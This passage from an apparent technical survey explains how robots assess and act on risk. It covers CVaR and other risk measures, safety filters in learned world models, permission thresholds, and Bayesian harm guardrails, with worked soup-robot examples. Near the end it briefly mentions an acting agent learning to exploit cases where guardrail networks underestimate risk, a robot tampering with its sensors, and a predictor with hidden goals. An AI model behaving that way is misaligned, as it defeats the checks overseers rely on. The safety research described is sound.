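- The average, or expected loss, multiplies each possible loss by its probability and adds the results.
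- The worst case is the largest loss that could happen at all.
- Value at risk (VaR) at 99% is the smallest number that the loss has at most a 1% chance of exceeding.
- Conditional value at risk (CVaR) over the worst 1% is the average loss within that worst 1% of cases.
- A cap on the probability of harm, which engineers call a chance constraint, rules out any action that is too likely to cause harm, however large or small the harm would be.

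Some invented numbers can illustrate the soup robot's choice. On the rug route, it has a 10% chance of spilling soup on the rug, which would be a loss of 10. On the route past the child, it has a 0.1% chance of scalding the child, which would be a loss of 900. If neither accident happens, the loss is zero.

| | Rug route | Route past the child | Preferred route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.0 | 0.9 | Past the child |
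| Worst case | 10 | 900 | Rug |
| 99% VaR | 10 | 0 | Past the child |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 10 | 90 | Rug |
| Chance of harm at most 1%? | No | Yes | Past the child |

The VaR of the route past the child is zero because a scald is so unlikely that it falls entirely within the worst 1% of cases, which VaR leaves out. CVaR is the average loss in those cases. If the robot made 1,000 trips past the child, the worst 1% would be one trip with a loss of 900 and nine with no loss, so the CVaR is 90. On the rug route, the worst ten trips all end in a spill, and the CVaR is 10.

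A robot that used the average, VaR or a 1% cap would carry hot soup past a child to protect a rug. A robot that used CVaR or the worst case would choose the rug route, as most people probably would. The worst case is a poor general rule, however, because almost any action could end in disaster. Majumdar and Pavone (2017) remark in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* that a self-driving car that had to rule out every crash would stay in the garage.

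Even with CVaR, the ranking depends on how much of the tail somebody chooses to average over. Over the worst 10% of cases, the CVaR is 10 for the rug route and 9 for the route past the child, so the ranking flips back. With these numbers, the switch happens at 9%.

The averages are so close that a small error in the forward model could also reverse their order. If the true chance of a scald were 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the average loss on the child's side would be 1.8. No evidence on learned forward models suggests that they can distinguish between those two probabilities.

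### What a risk measure should satisfy

Majumdar and Pavone try to narrow the choice of risk measure by proposing six conditions that any sensible one must meet, adapted from work on financial risk. They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that makes a robot's owner deposit money to cover the losses the robot might cause, and they treat the size of the deposit as the risk.

- Monotonicity: if one action costs at least as much as another whatever happens, its deposit must be at least as large.
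- Translation invariance: adding a certain cost of 5 to an action raises the deposit by 5.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every loss doubles the deposit, so a change of currency makes no difference.
- Subadditivity: the deposit for two robots or tasks together is no larger than the sum of their separate deposits.
- Comonotone additivity: if the losses from two tasks always rise and fall together, the joint deposit equals the sum, because combining the tasks spreads no risk.
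- Law invariance: two actions with the same probabilities of the same losses need the same deposit, whatever events cause the losses.

One popular measure fails all but the last of these. It adds the variance of the loss to the average, so that unpredictable actions count as riskier. Majumdar and Pavone compare two controllers under four equally likely disturbances. The first controller's losses are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second's are 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first is never worse and sometimes better, but its losses vary more, so it is rated riskier (3.75 against 3.44), and a robot using this measure would choose the second.

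VaR is not subadditive, meaning that the VaR of several actions together can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. For the soup robot, one trip past the child has a 99% VaR of 0. Ten independent trips have a 0.996% chance of at least one scald, so their combined VaR is still 0. With an eleventh trip, the chance rises to 1.09% and the combined VaR jumps to 900, although the separate VaRs still sum to 0. Majumdar and Pavone report that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision changed its guidelines in 2014 to replace VaR with CVaR for assessing market risk.

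CVaR, the average and the worst case all satisfy the six conditions. The conditions therefore rule out some bad measures but aren't enough to choose the soup robot's route, since one route is better by the average and the other by CVaR over the worst 1%. Majumdar and Pavone cite a theorem showing that every measure that satisfies all six conditions is a weighted mix of CVaRs over different shares of the worst cases. Someone still has to choose the weights, and Majumdar and Pavone suggest that a robot could learn them from how people weigh risks in the same kind of task.

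Another theorem in the paper gives a practical reason to use CVaR. Any measure that meets the first four conditions equals the average loss under the most pessimistic probabilities in some set. For CVaR over the worst 1%, the set allows any outcome to be up to 100 times as likely as the robot estimated. At that limit, the chance of a scald rises from 0.1% to 10%, and 10% of 900 is 90, the same figure as before. A robot using CVaR therefore has some protection against a forward model that underestimates rare dangers, but none if the model gives a danger zero probability, since multiplying zero by 100 leaves it at zero.

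The deposit story requires a price in money for every harm, including a child's burn, and the price of 900 had a large effect on the ranking. Under law invariance, it does not matter who bears the loss, which is a moral assumption. Majumdar and Pavone themselves doubt whether subadditivity and comonotone additivity make sense for low-level control. A humanoid robot's controller may penalise both leaning over and looking away from a target, but the robot cannot do the two tasks separately, so it is unclear what separate deposits would mean.

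Robots also make decisions in sequence, and even CVaR can then lead to inconsistent decisions. Suppose the robot will accept a plan only if the losses in the worst two-thirds of cases average 10 or less. The dog is equally likely to be asleep or awake, and the robot will find out which when it reaches the hall. If the dog is asleep, losses of 20, 0 and 0 are equally likely. If it is awake, losses of 12, 8 and 8 are equally likely. The worst two losses average 10 in both cases, so the robot would approve the plan in the hall whatever it found. While it is still in the kitchen, all six losses are equally likely. The worst four are 20, 12, 8 and 8, which average 12, so it rejects the plan.

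Majumdar and Pavone give an example with the same structure. They solve the problem by working backward one step at a time. The robot first calculates the risk it would estimate in the hall in each case, which is 10 in both, and then applies the risk measure to those two figures. This makes its judgments consistent over time, but they concede that the final number is harder to interpret than the CVaR of the total loss.

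### How small risks add up

Small risks add up over many actions. If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one harm in 10,000 actions is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63%. The corridor robot with the consequence engine made about two decisions a second, so it would make 10,000 in less than an hour and a half.

The same arithmetic applies across many robots. If 1,000 households each have a soup robot that takes the route past the child once a day, the manufacturer should expect about one scald a day, even though each robot computes a 99% VaR of zero for its own trip.

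Real actions are rarely independent. If a robot's camera cannot see glass, all of its decisions near a glass door are dangerous together, so harms cluster. If 10,000 actions each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm and all succeed or fail together, the chance of at least one harm is still only 1 in 10,000. Engineers who don't know how the risks are related can rely on the fact that the chance of at least one harm is never greater than the sum of the separate chances. To keep the risk over 10,000 actions to at most 1%, they can limit the risk of each action to one in a million.

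Limits on single steps can therefore look stricter than they are. In the crossing simulation by Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, the car kept the probability of a collision at or below 10% at each of five steps. If the probability were 10% at every step and the steps were independent, the chance of a collision over all five would be 41%. A limit per decision also becomes looser when a faster computer lets the robot make more decisions per minute, because each decision is allowed the same risk as before.

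Wang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DiffCVaR*, instead require a mobile robot to stay clear of everyone in a crowd for a whole run with at least a chosen probability. Enforcing this directly is intractable, so they impose a CVaR limit at each control step and prove that, with suitable limits, the whole run meets the requirement. The proof assumes that the robot's estimates of how people will move are correct.

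Their method also shows how CVaR relates to a cap on the probability of harm. The robot computes a safety margin from its distance to each person and how quickly that distance is changing. A negative margin breaks the safety condition. If the margin averages zero or more across the worst 5% of cases, it is negative in at most 5% of all cases. *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses the same relationship. The CVaR limit is usually stricter than the cap because a few very bad cases can pull the average below zero. When the margin follows a bell curve, the formula from Wang and colleagues implies that a CVaR limit at 5% keeps the chance of a negative margin to about 2%.

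### Risk measures in a crowd

Crowds are a good test for risk measures because nobody can predict exactly where each person will walk. *Risk-Sensitive Sequential Action Control with Multi-Modal Human Trajectory Forecasting* (Nishimura, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that repeatedly samples 30 possible futures for the people around it, each 4.8 seconds long, and adjusts its motion ten times a second. Each future has a cost J, which rises as the robot gets close to people or strays from its planned path.

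The robot minimises the entropic risk measure, (1/σ) log E[exp(σJ)], where J is the cost and E is the average over the sampled futures. The exponential makes high costs count for much more than low ones. For small σ, the measure is roughly the average cost plus σ/2 times the variance, and it approaches the average as σ approaches 0. A larger σ makes the robot more cautious.

Nishimura and colleagues first tested the robot in simulation among recorded pedestrians from three public scenes, with 100 runs in each. The recorded people could not react to the robot, so it alone had to avoid collisions. A comparison method that relied on people and the robot avoiding each other had several collisions. Raising σ from 0 to 1 made the robot's closest distance to a person more consistent, reducing the standard deviation by 11%, 12% and 24% in the three scenes. In the densest scene, with 36 to 54 people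 present at any moment, the cautious robot could not get near its goal.

The choice of σ may explain that failure. With 30 samples and σ = 1, the entropic measure is always within 3.4 points of the worst sampled future, while the penalty for being on top of one person can reach 100. So in effect, the robot planned for nearly the worst future it had sampled. But 30 samples will usually miss rare dangers. An outcome with a 0.1% chance, like the scald, would appear in none of them 97% of the time.

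The entropic measure also fails three of the conditions from Majumdar and Pavone, including positive homogeneity, so the units of loss matter. With σ = 0.001, the soup robot's rug route scores 1.0 and its route past the child scores 1.5. Multiplying every loss by ten raises the score for the route past the child to about 2,200. Anyone who rescales the losses therefore has to reset σ. Nishimura and colleagues chose this measure because their robot could compute it in real time, but they acknowledge that it provides no statistical assurance of safety.

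In a simple simulated crossing with one person, the robot became more likely to let the person go first as σ increased. Making the collision penalty higher or wider kept the robot farther from the person but had no consistent effect on who went first. The choice of risk measure can therefore change a robot's behavior in ways that adjusting the collision penalty does not.

In a real room with five volunteers, when the robot ignored how people would respond to its movements, it was unsafe at σ = 0 and too cautious at σ = 1. When its predictions included those responses, it had no collisions at either setting, and σ = 1 gave the best average results. But five runs per setting are far too few to measure a rare harm.

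More recent work mostly uses CVaR. Li, Guo and Li (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, trained a robot in simulation to cross a 12-metre square with 20 people in it. Each run receives a safety cost for collisions, near misses and entering areas where people might soon be. The system averages the costs of the worst 5% of recent runs, and if this average exceeds a set limit, training penalises unsafe behaviour more heavily. The robot also represents the uncertainty about each person's position as an ellipse, because predictions often err more in one direction than another. Earlier methods used circles, which have to be larger to cover the same errors.

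Li and colleagues then tested the robot on crowds that moved differently from those in training, including crossing and merging streams of people. It succeeded 5.7 to 7.4 percentage points more often than the best earlier methods and collided 5.4 to 6.6 points less often. The ellipses and the CVaR budget together produced these gains. Every collision has a cost of 3, the maximum for any step, so brushing someone's sleeve counts the same as knocking over a small child. The method takes the worst runs into account, but it measures how bad they are mostly by how often and how closely the robot gets in people's way.

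A fixed level of caution can leave a robot stuck in a dense crowd, as it did in the 2020 simulations. *Safe Navigation in Uncertain Crowded Environments Using Risk Adaptive CVaR Barrier Functions* (2025) lets the robot adjust its risk level as it moves, using rules that its designers wrote. In *DiffCVaR*, the robot learns when to adjust its risk level. A neural network proposes a motion, a risk level and an extra safety margin, and a second stage makes the smallest change to the motion that satisfies the resulting CVaR limits. Wang and colleagues report that DiffCVaR performed best overall among the methods they compared, including in two kinds of unfamiliar conditions. But the rewards used in training influence how much danger the robot will accept on behalf of the people around it.

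## Turning a risk estimate into a decision

Suppose the soup robot estimates that its route past the child carries a 0.2% chance of a scald. It still has to decide whether to take that route. It could choose the action with the lowest risk, or weigh each action's risk against its progress on the task. It could also reject every action whose risk exceeds a threshold and take the most useful of the rest. If every action exceeds the threshold, it can stop or retreat, as WAtcher does, or ask a person.

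The simplest rule is to always take the least risky action, but it usually works poorly. As long as waiting in the kitchen looks safer than any route, the robot will wait there. Weighing risk against progress avoids this problem, but it lets a large enough reward justify any amount of danger. A risk limit prevents this, but ignores differences below the limit. With a limit of 0.5%, a robot might take a route with a 0.4% chance of a scald over one with a 0.01% chance to save a few seconds. Designers can combine the two approaches by setting a limit and still weighing risks below it against progress.

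### Where a threshold comes from

Suppose an owner tells a robot to dust a shelf with a vase on it. Refusing leaves the shelf dusty, which is a loss of 1, while breaking the vase is a loss of 200. If the probability of breaking the vase is p, dusting has an expected loss of 200p. The robot should therefore refuse when 200p is greater than 1, or when p is above 0.5%. In general, the threshold is the loss from refusing divided by the loss from the harm.

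A robot therefore needs different limits for different harms. For an injury with a loss of 100,000, the threshold would fall to 0.001%, and the robot could enforce it only if its estimates were accurate at that scale. The derivation also measures risk by average loss. A robot that used CVaR over the worst 1% of outcomes would weight the vase 100 times as heavily and refuse to dust if the chance of breaking it exceeded 0.005%.

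Designers often tune thresholds by hand, and a small change can greatly affect how a robot performs. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) tested an existing method called SQRL, which estimates the chance that an action will lead to an accident and blocks actions above a limit. A simulated robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. With a limit of 0.1, the arm knocked over a red block in 28% of 50 runs and left the task unfinished in 4%. Halving the limit to 0.05 only reduced accidents to 22% of runs, but left 70% unfinished. An accident rate of 28% under a 10% limit suggests that the estimates were too low, although the risks of separate actions can add up to more than the limit.

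### Refusing has risks too

The 0.5% threshold applies only if refusing is safe. Suppose the robot has already lifted the vase to dust under it and has a 0.3% chance of dropping it while putting it back. Refusing to continue now has an expected loss of 1 + 200 × 0.3% = 1.6, so the robot should carry on unless p is above 0.8%. If q is the chance of harm from refusing, c the other loss from refusing and L the loss from the harm, the threshold becomes q + c/L.

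A large q can reverse the decision. If putting the vase back carried a 2% risk of breaking it, the robot should carry on even at a 2.2% risk, more than four times the original limit of 0.5%. Carrying on would have an expected cost of 4.4, compared with 5 for putting the vase back. A robot that never estimated q would keep the 0.5% limit and put the vase back.

A fallback that works now may also stop working a moment later. In another experiment by Nakamura and colleagues, a real robot arm picks up an open bag of Skittles. If the arm yanks the closed end of the bag upward too fast, the sweets will spill even if the arm then slows down or turns the bag. The robot therefore needs to predict, before each action, whether it will still have a safe fallback afterwards.

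### Keeping a way out

A safety filter sits between the part of the robot that proposes actions and the motors. It lets an action through only if the robot could still avoid harm afterwards. Otherwise, a backup policy takes control.

Suppose the soup robot is rolling toward the child at 1 m per second and can brake at 0.5 m per second squared without spilling, so it needs 1 m to stop. At 1.3 m from the child, it can still stop with 30 cm to spare. At 0.8 m, nothing bad has happened yet, but if the robot can only brake and the child stays put, it will either hit the child or brake hard enough to spill the soup. The filter therefore has to intervene while the robot is still at least 1 m away.

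Reachability analysis finds all such doomed states by working backward from the failures. In the version that most of these filters use, named after the mathematicians Hamilton and Jacobi, an engineer first defines a margin ℓ(s), which is negative if state s is a failure and positive otherwise. The analysis then computes a value V(s) for every state:

V(s) = min{ℓ(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a))}

Here f(s, a) is the state that follows when the robot takes action a in state s. The robot picks the action with the best future, and because of the minimum, V(s) is the smallest margin it will have from now on if it does its best. In the example, with distance as the margin, V is 0.3 m at the first position and −0.2 m at the second. A negative V means the robot can no longer avoid failure. The filter predicts the next state and hands over to the backup policy if that state's V is too low.

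Engineers can choose one escape in advance, such as braking, to avoid computing the best possible one. The filter then accepts an action only if braking afterwards would avoid every failure and bring the robot to a state where it can stay safely. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) includes a short proof that refusing an action and braking instead is safe if braking works from the present state. Braking then still works one step later, because the robot is only continuing the same manoeuvre. The proof assumes that each action has only one possible result and that the robot is safe once it has stopped. Both assumptions fail if, for example, a child runs into a stationary robot carrying hot soup.

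### Filters inside a learned world model

Reachability analysis traditionally needs equations for how everything moves, and nobody has good equations for sweets sliding around in a soft bag. Nakamura and colleagues instead ran the analysis inside a world model, which compresses camera images into a latent state, a list of numbers representing the scene, and predicts how an action will change it. A classifier trained on labelled images to recognise which latent states are failures supplies the margin ℓ. The system then learns V and a backup policy by practising within the model's predictions, so this stage requires no more spills by the real arm.

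In the block task, this filter reduced the share of runs with a toppled block from 36% to 20%, and every run still finished. The arm's own policy was trained with a penalty for toppling blocks, but it still lifted the green block when that meant knocking over a red one, which shows the weakness of trading risk against completing the task. In one recorded accident, V turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when they had fallen.

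For the real bag of Skittles, the team trained the model on 1,300 recordings, including 150 in which the arm spilled sweets while picking up the bag. They tested the filter on a deliberately bad policy, which had learned to lift a sealed bag by the wrong end. With an open bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were of a single sweet. The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the model could recognise an unfamiliar bag but not predict how it would move.

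A model can also fail on a danger that its training data never included. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give the example of a simulated car whose model has never seen it enter a certain forbidden area. When the model predicts what will happen if the car drives in, it wrongly shows the car reappearing somewhere safe, so the filter approves the drive. Their solution, UNISafe, measures uncertainty by having several predictors forecast each step. If the forecasts differ by more than a set amount, the filter counts the result as a failure, as it would a collision. The backup policy therefore learns to steer back toward familiar situations.

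UNISafe measures disagreement between its predictors in a way that leaves out ordinary randomness. If every predictor forecasts the same unpredictable wobble in a block, disagreement is low and doesn't trigger the filter. In 1,000 simulated attempts to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, the arm failed 41% of the time with no filter, 30% with the earlier filter and 20% with UNISafe. But UNISafe overrode about 38% of the arm's actions, compared with 7% for the earlier filter, and left 8% of the attempts unfinished, compared with 1%. A variant that didn't separate randomness from disagreement had slightly fewer failures, 18%, but left 28% of the attempts unfinished.

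Predictors can also agree on a wrong prediction, which is how UNISafe hit an obstacle in Cao and Bansal's slippery-road test. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction about a familiar situation may be false, and they don't claim that the whole system guarantees safety.

*AnySafe* (2025) presents a filter that lets a person specify the hazard with an image while the robot is in use. The filters described so far do nothing until the last moment and then take over completely, whereas *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) develops a filter that adjusts the proposed action smoothly.

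### What a filter cannot see

All of these filters depend on what the latent state contains. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) shows that a filter can produce unsafe behaviour when the latent state lacks the information that matters for safety. Mootz and colleagues show that missing information can also make a filter refuse too much. If a world model gives two scenes the same latent state, and a push is safe in one and dangerous in the other, the filter can refuse the dangerous push only by refusing the safe one too.

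They tested this on a simulated ball that had to roll through a U-shaped maze with a randomly placed block. They compared three filters, each of which checked five pushes at a time and braked the ball if it rejected them. The first used the latent state of the planner's own world model, the second used a world model that had also learned from examples of safe and dangerous pushes, and the third used a separate network that had learned only from those examples. The team set each threshold by conformal calibration, which means running the filter on dangerous examples it has not seen and choosing the threshold that would let only 2% of new ones through.

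All three filters let through about 2% of the dangerous pushes. The first two blocked 30% and 32% of the safe ones, while the filter with the separate network blocked 16%. The table shows the results when a planner used each filter.

| Filter | Goals reached | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 48% |
| Uses the planner's world model | 39% | 4% |
| Uses a world model that also learned safety | 32% | 1% |
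| Uses a separate safety network | 72% | 7% |
| Knows the block's exact position | 74% | 3% |

The goal figures cover the 109 runs in which the block did not cut the ball off from its goal, and the collision figures cover all 150 runs. The filter with the separate network prevented most of the collisions without reducing the number of goals the planner reached. The other two filters prevented slightly more collisions, but largely by keeping the ball from making progress.

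The planner's world model received images of the block but did not encode the block in its latent state. Mootz and colleagues showed this with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same pushes safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. The filter that used this model gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair.

A filter with this kind of blind spot can still meet an overall guarantee. That filter met its 2% target for dangerous pushes overall, but let through 15% of those in which the block was the danger. A household filter could similarly meet its target while missing most glass doors, if glass doors make up a small share of the hazards. The guarantee also applies only to dangers like those in the calibration data, which came from random pushes, and a planner may propose quite different pushes. Braking was also a reliable way to avoid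 danger in this maze, because nothing moved except the ball.

### Asking permission for critical actions

Asking a person makes sense when they know something the robot doesn't. Suppose interrupting the owner carries a loss of 0.2, and the owner always knows whether dusting would break the vase. The expected loss from asking is then 0.2 + p, because the robot still has to refuse when the vase would break. The robot should go ahead if p is below about 0.1%, refuse if it is above 80%, and ask in between. If the owner mistakenly approves one dangerous action in ten, asking is best only between about 0.11% and 3.8%, so the value of asking depends heavily on how accurate the answers are.

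In *The Concept of Action Criticality in AI Safety*, Spielberg and Azaria (2021) argue that a home robot saves its owner no work if it asks for permission every 30 seconds while making dinner. To limit these interruptions, their agent would give each planned step a criticality score from 0 to 1, based on how much harm it could do, and ask for approval only above a threshold. "Wash the dishes" would score low and "Smash the laptop with the hammer" would score high.

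Spielberg and Azaria argue that a criticality score must be high for every harmful action but may also be high for some harmless ones. This is their reply to the objection that judging potential harm takes as much intelligence as understanding human values, which is the problem that criticality is meant to avoid. For example, a robot can treat both putting detergent in the laundry and putting it in a salad as critical and let its owner decide, although people know that only the first is harmless. Similarly, the robot can ask before sending a secret military report to "B.M." without finding out who B.M. is, even though that determines whether sending it is harmful.

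A robot could split each command into its verb and its objects, then score it in three ways. A destructive verb applied to something valuable scores high, as does any command that mentions a dangerous object. The owner also lists people and things so precious that every action involving them needs approval. The overall score could be the highest of the three. To set the threshold, several people would vote on which sample actions need permission, and the designers would pick the highest threshold that still catches, say, 95% of those actions. The robot would then carry out the remaining 5% without asking.

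The reply is correct that allowing errors in one direction makes the problem easier. But a model that gave every action a score of 1 would also meet the requirement, and the owner would again have to answer questions every 30 seconds. The useful measure is how many harmless actions a model can clear without clearing a harmful one. Spielberg and Azaria did not build a model, so they have no evidence on this.

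Some dangers are hard to recognise. "Put the baby on the balcony", one of the paper's own examples, contains no dangerous verb or object but could be deadly in freezing weather. The paper acknowledges that recognising this takes common sense, and relies on the owner's list of precious people and things to cover such cases. In a home with a baby, the robot might then have to ask about a large share of what it does. The list can also be incomplete. In an imagined conversation, an owner asks why her robot put the cat in the fridge without checking with her. The robot had scored the action at 0.5, below its threshold of 0.7, and she adds the cat to the list.

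The proposal also assumes that an agent can recognize danger from the wording of a command, but "Carry the soup to the table" mentions neither the child nor the route. Spielberg and Azaria claim that an agent that asked its owner about every step would never pursue a harmful one, which assumes that the owner is reliable.

*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a software agent that uses a similar idea when it browses the web and handles files. A language model decides which actions need a person's approval. It is instructed to require approval for anything irreversible or potentially harmful, such as making a purchase, and whenever it is in doubt. Reversibility would be a useful test for robots too, because an owner can move a badly placed chair but can't undo a scald.

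### When the robot doubts its own model

So far, the robot has had a single estimate of each risk, but it may not know which model of the world is right. Suppose the soup robot has two theories about the child. It is 90% confident that the child is absorbed in a game, which would make the chance of a scald 0.1%, and 10% confident that the child is about to run to the kitchen, which would make it 50%. The average is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5.1%, while the pessimistic theory alone gives 50%.

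If the robot's confidence in each theory is justified, the cost formula should use 5.1%. But if the pessimistic theory is true, the real danger is nearly ten times that. A compromise is to use CVaR, here the average over the worst 20% of the robot's beliefs, which is about 25%.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, look for a number that is at least as high as the true risk when one of several candidate theories is true but nobody knows which. Averaging the theories' risk estimates can give a number that is too low if the true theory has little weight in the average. The highest estimate is never too low, but relying on it would mean that a single absurd theory could block an action. They therefore use the highest estimate among the theories that are still plausible given the evidence.

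They prove two main results. Both hold when the list of theories, which may be infinite, includes the true theory and that theory has a starting probability above zero. The robot updates each theory's probability by Bayes' rule as observations come in.

The first result requires all the theories to be different and the observations to be independent draws from a source that doesn't change. For each action, the rule multiplies the current probability of each theory by the chance of harm under that theory, and picks the theory with the largest product. For the soup robot, the products are 0.0009 and 0.05, so the rule picks the pessimistic theory and uses its estimate of 50%. After enough observations, the rule's estimate is never below the true risk, because the true theory becomes the most probable one, and another theory can then have a larger product only if it gives a higher chance of harm.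 But the theorem gives no way to tell when the robot has made enough observations.

The second result drops the requirement that observations be independent. A robot's observations aren't, because what it sees depends on what it has done. The rule now ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest chance of harm under any theory it has kept. The soup robot's pessimistic theory has a probability of 10%, and the two theories together have 100%, so the rule keeps the pessimistic theory if α is 10% or less.

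The theorem shows that if α is smaller than δ times the starting probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ this estimate never falls below the true risk. The proof relies on evidence rarely counting strongly against a true theory. The chance that the theory's probability ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If such a stock had more than a 1 in 20 chance of rising to 20 times its price, people could make money on average by buying it and waiting.

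This condition is hard to meet. If the true theory starts with a probability of one in 1,000 and the designers want 95% assurance, α has to be below 0.005%. The designers also have to guess that starting probability, since they don't know which theory is true. A real kitchen is also unlikely to match any theory on the list exactly, so the robot might settle on the closest one, which could still underestimate the danger.

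The second result is also useful when the record of harm could be wrong. As long as a robot's sensors work, the theory that an action causes harm and the theory that it causes the sensors to record harm fit the data equally well. With a small enough α, the rule keeps both. If tampering with the sensors is harmful under the first theory, the robot can avoid ever tampering with them.

### The exploding slot machine

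Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. The player knows ten yes-or-no features of each lever but has to work out which features count toward its average payout. Each of the 1,024 possible answers is a theory. The machine explodes if a single payout exceeds a limit, so the levers that pay best are also the most dangerous. A game lasts up to 25 pulls, and a guardrail blocks any lever whose estimated chance of an explosion is above a threshold.

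With α close to zero, the second rule blocked almost every lever, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked few levers and the machine often exploded. The first rule was about as cautious as the second with a low α. At intermediate values of α, the second rule did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories, sometimes slightly better or worse. The averaging guardrail prevented every explosion when its threshold was strict.

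The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the pessimistic rules to the average. But the test favoured averaging, because the true answer was drawn from the same uniform distribution that the player started with. The player's confidence in each theory was therefore justified by design, whereas the pessimistic rules are meant for cases in which that confidence is misplaced. The theorem also provides little support for the settings that worked best, since with 1,024 equally likely theories it guarantees nothing once α is above about 0.1%.

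The threshold mattered even for a guardrail that knew the true theory. With a limit of 10%, it still allowed many explosions, because 25 pulls with a 10% risk each have a 93% chance of causing at least one. If a guardrail blocked every lever, the game ended without harm, but a robot holding hot soup can't safely end its task by refusing every action.

### Objections and later work

Bengio and colleagues warn that the rule may be far too cautious, because a simple theory can fit all the data and still treat harmless actions as harmful. With α at 0.005%, a theory with a probability of one in 10,000 could stop the soup robot by assigning a 50% chance to a scald. If the robot averaged across theories instead, this one would add only 0.005 percentage points to the estimated risk. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could be one way to limit the excess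 caution.

The rule is also hard to compute. The robot would have to track the probability of every theory and search for the most pessimistic plausible one before each action. Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks in advance to approximate both steps. Errors in the networks would then affect the bound, and the researchers warn that the agent proposing the actions might learn to find cases where the networks underestimate the risk.

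Later papers keep the basic idea but change how the system responds to risk. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would estimate the chance that another AI's action causes harm and block the action if that chance exceeds a threshold. It would also refuse questions about situations it considers nearly impossible, where its estimates would be unreliable. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that hands control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty makes it risky to continue. The paper proves that the agent, while acting on its own, will not cause any given event that is simple enough to describe unless the mentor has already caused it. It does not provide a version that a computer could run, which it leaves to future work.

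*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that compares an action with doing nothing instead of with a fixed limit. It blocks the action if the odds of harm rise by more than a set factor. Like the cost formula, this rule takes the risk of inaction into account, but it uses only the ratio between the odds, not their size. Doubling the odds from one in a million to two in a million gets the same score as doubling them from one in eight to one in four, though the cost formula would usually allow the first action and block the second.

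The 2026 paper's proof also explicitly leaves out the danger that a home robot mostly faces, which is mistakes from too little data or computing power, such as failing to foresee that a child will run. The proof supports only the claim that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that underestimates harm in a coordinated way, as one with hidden goals might.

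## Training a risk predictor on recorded hazards

The soup robot could also learn to estimate risk from records of what has happened to robots before. Each record would contain a situation, an action and a label, which is 1 if something dangerous followed and 0 if not. A neural network takes the situation and the action and produces a score ρ between 0 and 1. The training penalty is −log ρ for each dangerous example and −log(1 − ρ) for each safe one, and an algorithm adjusts the network to reduce the total penalty. For a dangerous example, the penalty is about 2.3 if the network's score is 0.1, but only about 0.1 if the score is 0.9. If 3 out of 100 examples that look the same to the network are dangerous, the total penalty is lowest when the network gives all of them a score of 0.03.

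The main difficulty is getting the labels. A network needs many dangerous examples to learn from, and it would be unethical to collect them by deliberately injuring people, for instance by scalding children.

### Learning from falls and from warnings

In his doctoral thesis, *Safety of Autonomous Cognitive-oriented Robots*, Ertle (2013) tests two ways for a robot to learn what its hand-written safety principles leave out.

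The first was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. A simulated agent had to cross a grid beside a cliff. It lost 1 point for each step and 500 for each fall. The cliff grew twice during the experiment, so a path that had been safe could now lead over the edge. Ertle tested two standard learning algorithms, each with five rules for when to try something new. He compared how often they fell with how often an agent moving at random would have fallen in the same number of steps.

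Most of the combinations soon found safe paths with well-chosen settings, but several kept falling with badly chosen ones. Every combination had to fall several times before it learned to avoid the cliff, which rules out this kind of learning for a robot near a real child. Because many combinations still did much better than random movement, Ertle suggests that learning could help a robot that has no other plan for a situation, perhaps by treating a press of the emergency button as a large penalty.

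The second method was to learn from a person's warnings. A demonstrator wearing a head-mounted camera moved an iron on an ironing board and pressed a key whenever the situation was risky, such as when the iron stood still on the board. Software tracked the positions, angles and speeds of the iron and the board. Three demonstrations produced 3,633 examples, 724 of them risky. From these, Ertle trained a decision tree, which classifies a situation by applying a series of yes-or-no tests. The tree identified 85% of the risky moments in a fourth demonstration, and judging from the reported scores, about a quarter of its warnings were false.

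The results were worse for a task in which a narrow object could topple off another one. The tree detected 75% of the risky moments after two demonstrations but only 61% after three. With so few demonstrations, adding one can apparently make the results much better or much worse.

This method needs no accidents, because the demonstrator can give a warning before anything burns. An engineer can also read the finished tree. The one for ironing mostly tested sensible conditions, such as whether the iron was moving fast enough and whether it was standing upright, but it also had a stray branch that tested another angle. For severe hazards, Ertle recommends that designers use the method only during development and check the rules it produces. The tree also can't learn about dangers that the demonstrator didn't think to show.

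### Handing over control

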